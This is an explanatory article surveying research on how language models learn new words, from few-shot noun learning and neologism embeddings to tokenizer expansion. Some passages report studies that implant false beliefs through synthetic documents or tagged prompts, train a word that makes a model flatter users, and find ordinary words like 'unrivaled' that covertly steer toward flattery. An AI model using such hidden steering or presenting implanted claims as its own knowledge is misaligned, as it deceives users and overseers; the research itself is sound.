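Misra and Kim present their findings as predictions to test with children. They first checked that the models reproduced some known results. For example, children extend a new verb more readily from the double-object form to the "to" form than the reverse. For this result, they compared scores on two different sets of sentences, so part of the difference may come from the sentences themselves.

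### Singular and plural from five sentences

In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) had already found that a few sentences can teach a model whether a noun is singular or plural. They added the singular "wug" and the plural "wuz" to the vocabularies of GPT-2 and BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, and fine-tuned each model on five sentences at a time. They tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to "The wug walks" than to "The wug walk", and whether it could choose correctly between "himself" and "themselves".

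After fine-tuning on five sentences with "is" or "are" before an adjective, or with "himself" or "themselves", the models handled the new nouns about as well as real ones. Sentences with only a present-tense verb helped less. Clues from meaning alone had mixed effects. "The wug worked all alone" taught the models to prefer "himself", but no type of sentence about a single wug led to correct answers across all the tests in both models.

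Yu and colleagues also tested hundreds of real nouns. A noun's frequency in a large body of text explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores, even though some nouns were more than ten thousand times as common as others. This is puzzling because, if five sentences are enough, the models should have learned every common noun well, and they had not. Some nouns did consistently better than others across tests and models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The study tested only the grammatical number of nouns for people and animals, so frequency may still matter for learning what a word means.

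### Drawing conclusions from what was learned

Using a new word in a sentence is easier than reasoning with it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model draws better conclusions from statements in its prompt or from the same statements in its fine-tuning data (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and, in most tests, nonsense words.

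In the simplest test, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, it learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, which together imply that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both tests when the statements were in its prompt, and the advantage was larger on the second.

The difference was largest with an existing set of statements about invented celebrities. Fine-tuning taught the model that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, but when a question began with the description, the model almost never chose the right name. It always preferred names that had come after a description in training. Researchers call this failure of fine-tuning the reversal curse. With the statements in its prompt instead, the model was right almost every time.

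The largest test used a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by made-up words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The fine-tuning data had 2,200 short articles and quizzes about the renamed categories. Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in this test, and the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the text gave only one fact.

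Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had a model write rephrasings of the text and conclusions from it, then added these to the training data. It then often did better than putting the text in the prompt. So a model trained on only one wording of a definition may be able to use the word in only one direction. For example, it might explain what a dax is but fail to produce "dax" when asked for the name of that instrument. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, now old, and the nonsense words may have lowered its scores when the text was in the prompt.

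What a model learns from fine-tuning holds up better when challenged than what it learns from a prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make a Llama model treat false claims as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. With a persuasive prompt, the model used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when another model argued against it. After training on 40,000 artificial documents that assumed the claim, the model usually defended it. Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The model also applied the fine-tuned claims well in related tasks, largely because the documents were so varied. This fits the improvement that Lampinen and colleagues got from adding rephrasings and conclusions.

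### Trust in marked definitions

A model may use some definitions more than others, depending on how they are marked. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with random strings. Each definition consisted of a tag, the new string and the person's name. The tags were also random strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first.

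In the first stage of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions with answers and on definitions that each had one of two tags. One tag always marked true definitions, and the other always marked false ones. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings, some with each tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the tag for true definitions.

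The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not just memorised one kind better. Second-stage training also gave it no reward for treating the tags differently. The researchers do not have a full explanation, but they found that learning a definition and learning the answers to its questions changed the parameters in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition alone might therefore also improve the answers.

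In a variation, only 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true. The model relied more on the false definitions with that tag than on true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions. A model could therefore accept a false definition from a source that is nearly always right.

These experiments used artificial data, and the effect disappeared when the person's name came before the string. One result also went against the pattern, because the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string.

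Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept statements marked with a tag, for use in safety tests where a model has to take something false as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag containing the relevant fact before each document, then put new false facts in the tag in the model's prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

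The original model also often accepted a tagged fact, but its answers almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Training therefore made the model present the contents of its prompt as its own knowledge. If the tag defined a coined word, someone reading only the answer couldn't tell that the definition came from the prompt. The trained model was still easier to persuade to drop a false fact than models trained on documents about that fact.

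### Spillover into unrelated answers

Training a model on new text can also change its answers about other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a strange passage about hurricanes, which said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The model then sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

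The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts, training a model on one text at a time. Each text contained one of twelve keywords, all of them names of colours, places, jobs or foods. They measured spillover by how much more likely the keyword became in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

spillover = average of *P*after(keyword | sentence opening) / *P*before(keyword | sentence opening)

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that opening is 100. The average covers many such openings. There was much less spillover to openings on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

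The best predictor of spillover was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training. Spillover was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and rare above that. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. The pattern was already clear after a model had been trained on a text three times, with other training in between. It was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

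All twelve keywords were existing words. A coined word would usually have a probability far below one in a thousand before training, so it might spill over easily, but the study did not test this.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce this spillover. One was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word gradually. A rewritten passage might first say that joy has a colour, then that the colour is a bright red, and only then call it vermilion. This cut spillover by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models. The other was to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the parameters, which cut spillover in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. The models still learned the original text with either method. The researchers do not know why discarding the largest changes works.

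### Learning what no training text states

In the experiments with tagged definitions, the model could answer a question about "xyz" even though the definition was only in a separate training document. This is out-of-context learning, in which a model uses information from its training that is not in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found it less reliable than using the same information when it is in the prompt.

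Models can sometimes infer something that none of their training documents states. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites two examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that models can infer a hidden value from indirect evidence spread across many documents. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it. For instance, a model trained on examples of cautious choices might call itself cautious even if that word never appeared in the examples.

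A model could learn a coined word the same way, from uses that never define it. Searching the training data for a definition would then find nothing. Asking the model what the word means might reveal more, but its answer could be wrong, so someone would have to check it against how the model uses the word.

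## Storing a concept in one trained word vector: neologism learning

Neologism learning lets researchers check a model's explanation of a new word against the model's behaviour. They add the word to an already trained model, train only the word's embedding, ask the model what the word means, and test whether the answer has the same effect as the word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested it in detail on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), and presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2026.

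Nonce2Vec and the "pilked" experiments also trained a single vector, but they tested which words the new word resembled or which sentences it fitted. In neologism learning, the new word works as an instruction that changes how the model answers a question.

### Training the vector

Suppose the new word "glim" should stand for flattery. The researchers add "glim" to the vocabulary as one token, copy its starting embedding from a neutral word, such as "single", and freeze the rest of the model. They add "Give me a glim answer." to each question in the training data, such as "How do I get promoted?"

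Each prompt comes with a chosen response, which a stronger model wrote under an instruction to flatter the user, and a rejected response, which is an ordinary answer. Training adjusts the embedding of "glim" so that the frozen model becomes more likely to produce the chosen response. None of the training examples defines the word.

The simplest objective for this is the likelihood loss:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

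Here *x* is the prompt with the new word, *y* is the chosen response and *y*ₜ is its token at position *t*. The loss is the score from the "pilked" experiments with the sign reversed and without the averaging, so it falls as the chosen response becomes more likely.

The likelihood loss does not use the rejected response. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a preference loss, which has two parts, both measured relative to the model before training. The first part falls as the chosen response becomes more likely compared with the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen response becomes more likely on its own. The second part is necessary because the first can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. This happened in early experiments, and the model's writing deteriorated.

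For example, say the chosen response starts with a log probability of −60 and the rejected one with −40, and training moves them to −70 and −82. The chosen response's log probability was 20 lower than the rejected one's and is now 12 higher, so the comparison has improved by 32. But the chosen response has also become less likely, falling from −60 to −70, and the second part of the loss penalises this.

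The first part of the formula in both papers appears to have a wrong sign, adding the original model's preference where it should subtract it. In the example, subtracting gives 12 − (−20) = 32, the actual improvement, while adding gives −8. The position paper describes the loss in terms of a change relative to the original model, which implies subtraction. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), which introduced this family of losses, also measures changes in probability against the model before training. According to an online summary of the ICLR version of *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the published formula still has the plus sign. If the researchers' code had it too, training would still have pushed in the right direction, but harder and for longer on examples where the original model strongly favoured the rejected response.

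### Results for seven concepts

Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven concepts. They took 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection of user questions, and sampled responses three times for each, which gave 2,100 training examples per word. They tested each word on 100 other questions and measured how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training data:

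gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (training data score − usual score)

The table gives the results and those for two kinds of description that Gemma gave of each word. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, rated flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10.

| Concept | Usual score | Training data | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | −1% |
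| Short answer (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and only the word for long answers clearly failed. Training with the likelihood loss alone lowered the average to 70% and made the words for flattery and frequent use of "like" much weaker.

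The method also worked for narrower topics. The researchers picked five concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, and trained a word for each. One word made Gemma refer to islands, so a question about promotion might get an answer about being stuck far from "the promotion mainland". On a scale from 0 to 2 that also counts fluency and relevance, the island word scored 1.89, compared with 1.92 for responses written with a full description of the concept and 0.4 for ordinary responses.

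These results come from prompts with the same phrasing as in training. For five of the seven concepts, the researchers also tried other phrasings, and the average fell from 101% to 75%. Training on ten phrasings and six negated ones raised it to 96%. They also tested negated requests such as "Give me an answer which is not glim". A word trained on a single phrasing still had about a quarter of its usual effect when negated. Training on more phrasings reduced this to about a tenth. But a model that ignored the new word completely would have done even better on this measure, so the test cannot show that Gemma understood "not glim" as a request for the opposite.

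Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it responds to prompts without the new word exactly as it did before. Ordinary fine-tuning can change those responses too, as it did when "vermilion" spilled over into unrelated answers.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also teach a concept by example. Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told it to infer the new word's meaning from them. Across five concepts, these prompts closed 46% of the gap on average, compared with 101% for the trained words. For one of the concepts, frequent use of "like", the prompt closed only 13%.

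The comparison is uneven, because the trained words were trained on 2,100 examples. The result also depends on the model. Given the same ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%. A strong model may therefore need no training to pick up simple concepts like these.

Training helped more with a concept that is hard to state or recognise. The researchers trained three words together, for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer. They called the last concept "likely". The training data included requests for combinations, such as "a numerical, likely answer". The researchers compared the trained words with prompts containing five examples.

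| Request | Five examples in the prompt | Trained words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The score for a single concept is the share of answers that meet it. The score for a combination is the harmonic mean of the shares for its concepts, which is low if any share is low. For example, shares of 0.77 for numbers and 0.24 for likelihood give a score of 2 × 0.77 × 0.24 / (0.77 + 0.24) = 0.37.

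The trained words did better only when the request included "likely", and part of that advantage may come from brevity. The word for short answers produced "likely" answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did. Still, the word for "likely" seems to carry some meaning beyond brevity. Adding it to a request for numbers raised the share of "likely" answers from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at 4–5%.

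### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma could often describe the new words, although no training example defined them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization, and it is a case of out-of-context learning. For example, Gemma said the word for wrong answers stood for incomplete or incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug".

Such a description may be false, so the researchers tested it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured the model's behaviour again. For example, if Gemma gave "lengthy" as a synonym for a new word, they would check whether "Give me a lengthy answer" makes its answers as long as the new word does.

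The researchers collected two kinds of description. For synonyms, they asked Gemma to list words with the same meaning. For long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve open questions about the new word, such as what kind of responses it stands for, then asked nearly the same questions without the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a single instruction based on both sets of answers. The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, close to the 92% for the words themselves. The first synonym on each list closed 25% on average, or 15% excluding the concept of single-sentence responses, where the synonym worked unusually well. Choosing the best synonym for each concept raised the average to 39%.

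The 83% figure overstates how well Gemma can explain its new words, because a stronger model, Gemini, wrote the final descriptions and could also see how Gemma behaved. For example, Gemma often used "like" when answering the questions about the word for frequent "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the pattern directly from those answers. Gemini's instruction recommended fillers such as "like", but also a "solitary, introspective" tone that was not part of the concept.

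A description can also pass plug-in evaluation without meaning the same as the word, because the test measures only the behaviour the researchers chose to score. The word for wrong answers was trained on data with factual errors, but Gemini's instruction for it was to use random words, strings of characters, misspellings and cut-off sentences. This instruction raised the wrongness score by more than the word did (127% against 103%), although a string of random characters is very different from a plausible factual mistake.

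Some synonyms seem to be left over from the starting embedding. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Hewitt and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, but it suggests that a model's synonyms may reflect the starting embedding as well as what training added. Repeating the training from different starting words would help separate the two.

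### "Lack" and "unrivaled"

The researchers found plug-in evaluation useful after an apparent failure. They had trained a word to represent single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "lack" and "absence". In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they write that they had hoped for something like "concise" and at first considered "lack" a negative result.

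They then prompted Gemma with "Give me a lack answer", and its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training data averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's original answer length and that of the training data. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named the main ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." According to the blog post, explicitly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone.

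The effect carried over to models without the trained word. With "lack", the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem to people unrelated to a concept but steer a model towards it. They also found that not every odd word shortens answers. "Record", which Gemma gave as a synonym in another test of the same concept, left the average at 42.8 sentences.

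"Lack" may be less alien than the term implies. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that the answer should leave things out. The online summary of the ICLR version mentions another explanation, that GPT-5 may have read "lack" as a shortened or misspelled "laconic". GPT-5's answers fell from 29 sentences to 5.5 with "lack", and it sometimes mentioned the word "laconic". Hewitt and colleagues had noted that the two words share no word pieces, but a model can connect words without shared pieces. The explanation is plausible because Kaplan and colleagues found that models can often match a misspelled word to the correct one. The strongest synonym for this concept was an ordinary word, "statement", which cut Gemma's answers to 7 sentences.

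Similarly, Gemma gave "unrivaled" as a synonym for the word trained on flattery, and asking for "an unrivaled answer" raised its flattery score from 1.6 to 3.3, a quarter of the way to the training data's score. "Unparalleled" raised it to 3.9. Most people would expect such requests to produce a better answer, or perhaps a boastful one, but not compliments to the person asking. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, because "unrivaled" is a word of praise. The starting word, "single", may also have contributed, since Gemma's list of synonyms included "unique", "distinct" and "individual".

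Someone who reads a prompt for "an unrivaled answer" would have no reason to suspect that the phrase makes the model more flattering. A list of suspicious words would not help much, because these words are common and harmless in nearly every other context. However, the effects in these tests were partial, and the researchers found them by asking a model about words they had trained. No one knows how many ordinary words have such unexpected effects.

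### Compared with fine-tuning and plain instructions

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared the method with low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to the model. They taught Mistral 7B two concepts, answers under 50 words and answers suitable for young schoolchildren. The new word had 4,096 trainable numbers, while the low-rank matrices had about 3.4 million. Both methods were trained on the same responses, with the same loss and settings.

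| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Plain instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The negative result for fine-tuning is misleading. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which raised its average answer to 346 words, compared with 303 for the original model. Its median answer had 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues also did not search for the best fine-tuning settings, and the repetition suggests that theirs were poor. Their results support the claim that one vector can do a job that usually takes many more parameters, but not that it generally does the job better.

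The last row of the table challenges the method more, because the plain instruction worked as well as the new word for short answers and considerably better for children's answers, with no training. The researchers had used this same instruction to generate the training data. For concepts that English already describes well, a trained word mainly saves space in the prompt.

A trained word is more useful where instructions fail. In the position paper's test, Gemma 2B, a smaller and older model, never produced the 600 to 1,000 words requested. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request, many answers had the right length. Another trained word made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would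 include it 69% of the time.

Park and colleagues also let their model write the new word, which Hewitt and colleagues had prevented. When asked what the word for children's answers meant, the model sometimes produced strings that are not English words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that these strings were attempts to write the new word, which failed because the model had seen that word only in prompts.

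### Learning a word from definitions: Concept Tokens

All of these words came from examples of behaviour, but in *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a single embedding on definitions. They collected several definitions of a concept and replaced its name with a new token. They then trained the token's embedding with the likelihood loss to make the definitions more probable, keeping Llama 3.1 8B frozen. No single vector can reproduce many different definitions word for word, so they expected the embedding to capture what the definitions had in common.

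Their first concept was hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things fluently. They used 20 paragraphs of definitions with 102 mentions of the word, then tested the token on 1,000 trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of each outcome. Precision is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
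|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not generate [token]" | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 | 44.6 |
| None | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| "Generate [token]" | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 | 34.6 |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 | 44.8 |

The token changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, so the model had learned something about the concept from definitions alone. The model hallucinated less because it declined to answer more questions, including many it would have got right, so the token did not make it more reliable. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had much the same effect.

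The results were more favourable for the second concept, recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply "She likes reading. What kind of books?" When the prompt named the technique "recasting", Llama recast only 17% of the faulty sentences and openly corrected 78%. With the trained token, it recast 62%. With all the definitions in the prompt, it recast 94%, but it also "corrected" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% with the token. It asked a follow-up question, as the prompt required, in 63% of its replies, compared with 98% with the token. The full definitions seem to have drawn the model's attention away from its other instructions.

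Sastre and Rosá also tested whether a token can store new facts. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a fictional Montevideo landmark that they had a model invent. With the first token, Llama answered questions about the Eiffel Tower correctly. With the second, it wrote sensibly about a famous tower in Uruguay but often made up its height, dates and builders.

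Lack of space in the vector does not fully explain this result. In earlier work, researchers trained single vectors from which a frozen model could exactly reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens. But each of those vectors was fitted to one fixed text, while the Austral Tower article was longer and split into many passages that shared one token. The Eiffel Tower token only had to point to knowledge already in the model's weights, which is easier. A trained word can therefore make a model seem convincingly familiar with a new subject when it has learned little more than the theme.

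### Combining separately trained words

Part of the appeal of neologism learning is that trained words might combine as freely as ordinary ones. Park and colleagues put both of their words in one prompt. This closed 84.5% of the gap for short answers but only 23.4% for children's answers, down from 69.2% with the word for children's answers alone. They had trained the words separately, so the two had never appeared together.

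Two later projects tried to solve this problem in different ways. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), the researchers trained a token for each behaviour, then froze those tokens and trained one more to mean "and". The "and" token also worked for behaviours and combinations that were not in its training data. Larger models trained only on pairs could also handle three behaviours at once. The tokens controlled behaviour better than written instructions did, and using both worked better still.

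In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained tokens for skills, such as a way of transforming a string of digits. Every training example required the new skill, and most also required skills the model already had, so the token could not just learn one fixed task. Tokens they had trained only separately also worked when used together, both on digit puzzles and on a language benchmark.

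Berthon and colleagues also found that some ordinary words already work like skill tokens. XOR is an operation that gives 1 when two binary digits differ, and XNOR gives 1 when they match. Several open models did much better on XOR problems when the prompt contained the name "XOR" than when it explained the operation in words. Using the name "XNOR", which is about fifteen times rarer in print, did not help in this way. They conclude that a word can come to encode a procedure if a model sees it often enough. However, earlier theoretical work that they cite implies that training a new embedding can teach a frozen model a task only if the model already has most of what the task requires.

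### The argument for a shared vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that new words are necessary for understanding AI systems, not just convenient for controlling them, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. The program may have recognised a pattern for which people have no name. Other researchers later extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so people can learn at least some concepts of this kind.

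A new word would let people refer to such a concept, and use it alongside other words, before they fully understand it. It could also guard against wishful interpretation. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, whereas an invented name would have left open how closely the unit matches that meaning.

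Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack, although some people expect the difference in concepts to disappear as models improve. They also argue that people need descriptions at a more useful level of detail than the complete map of a model's internal mechanisms that others would prefer. They point out that a complete map of connections has not been enough to explain even a tiny worm's nervous system.

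A harder objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but argue that it would be unworkable, like describing a house each time instead of saying "house". Their later results give the objection some support, since long descriptions in ordinary English did as well as the trained word, or better, for four of the seven concepts, and nearly as well for flattery. But all seven were human concepts that the researchers had themselves specified in a sentence or two of English. The "likely" concept is a better test of the argument because it depends on another model's probabilities, and the trained word clearly outperformed examples in the prompt for that concept.

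The position paper has one experiment in which the concept came from the model. Gemma 2B wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers used its highest- and lowest-rated answers to train a word for what Gemma considers good. When they used the new word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average. When they asked for an "extremely not" good answer, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds. The researchers learned from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but they could also see that in the ratings they had used for training. The experiment therefore does not show that a trained word can teach people something about a model that they could not have found more directly.

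## Adding thousands of tokens to a model: tokenizer expansion

Neologism learning adds one token for one concept. Developers also add tokens by the thousand, mainly because tokenizers split some languages into far more pieces than others. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) compared translations of the same 997 sentences. With GPT-2's tokenizer, a Hindi sentence took on average 7.5 times as many tokens as the English one. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary cut this to 1.6 times, but Shan, a language of Myanmar, still needed 8 times as many tokens as English.

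These extra tokens cost money, because companies usually charge by the token and each token a model writes takes another round of computation. They also take up limited space in the prompt. Models tend to perform worse in these languages too, though this is partly because they were trained on less text in them. Specialist fields have a milder form of the same problem, and *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) describes a tokenizer expansion for online shopping.

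### One word before and after

Suppose a tokenizer splits "dermatologist" into three tokens. A developer could continue byte-pair encoding on medical text, which might add two merges:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Before | der + mat + ologist |
| After the first new merge | dermat + ologist |
| After the second new merge | dermatologist |

The model now receives one embedding instead of three. Its early layers no longer have to combine the pieces, but the new embedding has to supply the information that the pieces supplied.

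In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) show the reverse with a real word. They deleted merges from the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, which turned "Infrastructure" from one token into three. The model could repeat the word, spell it and count its letters when it was a single token, but failed at least one of these tasks after the split.

### Doubling a vocabulary

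Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) roughly doubled the vocabulary of LFM2-8B-A1B, a model Liquid AI built to run on phones and laptops, and described the method in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*. The original vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens suited English, seven other languages and computer code. The researchers kept the existing merges and learned new ones from multilingual text. They copied the embeddings of 63,151 old tokens unchanged and added 61,866 new tokens. Each new token splits exactly into old ones, so they set its initial embedding to the average of those tokens' embeddings.

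In the first stage, the researchers trained the model to predict the next token in 600 billion tokens of text, much of it in languages whose words the old tokenizer had split badly. They updated only the new embeddings and kept the layers and the copied embeddings frozen. In the second stage, they trained all the parameters on another 400 billion tokens in a balanced mix of languages. Together, the two stages added about 3% to the 35 trillion tokens the model had already trained on.

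The first two rows of the table give average scores on eight tests and on the two coding tests among them. The other rows give accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gets 25%.

| | Old vocabulary | New vocabulary, untrained | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tests | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Code | 30.9 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 37.2 |
| Spanish | 57.5 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
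| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |

The first stage recovered most of what the model had lost, but performance on code was still three points below its old level, and Hindi and Vietnamese had improved only slightly. This is probably because the frozen layers had learned to process these languages as strings of fragments. New embeddings can identify each word, but the layers cannot adjust to reading whole words until they are trainable too.

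It is harder to tell what caused the gains in the second stage, because that stage included a lot of extra training, some in Hindi and Vietnamese, and the researchers did not give a model with the old vocabulary the same training for comparison. The results therefore show that a model can keep its abilities through an expansion, but not that larger tokens improve its understanding.

The savings are clearer. The new tokenizer needs a quarter as many tokens for Thai and well under half as many for Hindi and Vietnamese. Each token takes slightly longer to write, because the model has to choose from a larger vocabulary. Smith and colleagues estimated the overall effect as

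speed-up per character = (old token count / new token count) × (new tokens per second / old tokens per second)

For Hindi on a phone, this gives 2.38 × 0.906 = 2.16, so the model writes Hindi about twice as fast. English needs almost as many tokens as before, so the model writes it about 9% more slowly.

Two failed versions show how easily an expansion can damage a model. When the researchers also trained the copied embeddings in the first stage, the model scored 1.8% on one programming test, compared with 43.9% when those embeddings stayed frozen, and it kept repeating itself. LFM2 uses the same embedding to read a token and to predict it, so changing the copied embeddings probably broke the match between the old tokens and the frozen layers. When the second stage used mostly English text, the model scored 27.0% on a mathematics test in English instead of 61.8%. Neither mistake lowered the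 model's score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

### Choosing a starting embedding

The simplest way to initialize a new token's embedding is to use the average of all existing embeddings, which is the default in a widely used software library. This keeps the new embedding from being an outlier but gives the model no information about the token. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), which used this method for Amharic and Tigrinya, notes that all new tokens start with the same embedding and differ only once training begins.

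The average of a token's old pieces is more informative. If embeddings had just two numbers, those for "dermatologist" might be:

- der: (0.2, 0.6)
- mat: (0.4, −0.2)
- ologist: (0.9, 0.2)

The new embedding would start at ((0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3, (0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2)/3) = (0.5, 0.2). Its length is 0.54, while the three pieces have an average length of 0.67. Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions, because they partly cancel out.

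*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 starting points for 25,600 Hindi tokens added to an Nvidia model. The table gives the loss on Hindi text (lower is better) for some of these starting points, before training and after 50 training steps (about 0.4 billion tokens).

| Starting embedding | Before training | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.35 | 5.53 |
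| Average of existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Prediction by a small trained network | 12.20 | 3.66 |
| Weighted average of five similar tokens | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Average of the token's pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Best variant of the average of pieces | 7.26 | 2.72 |

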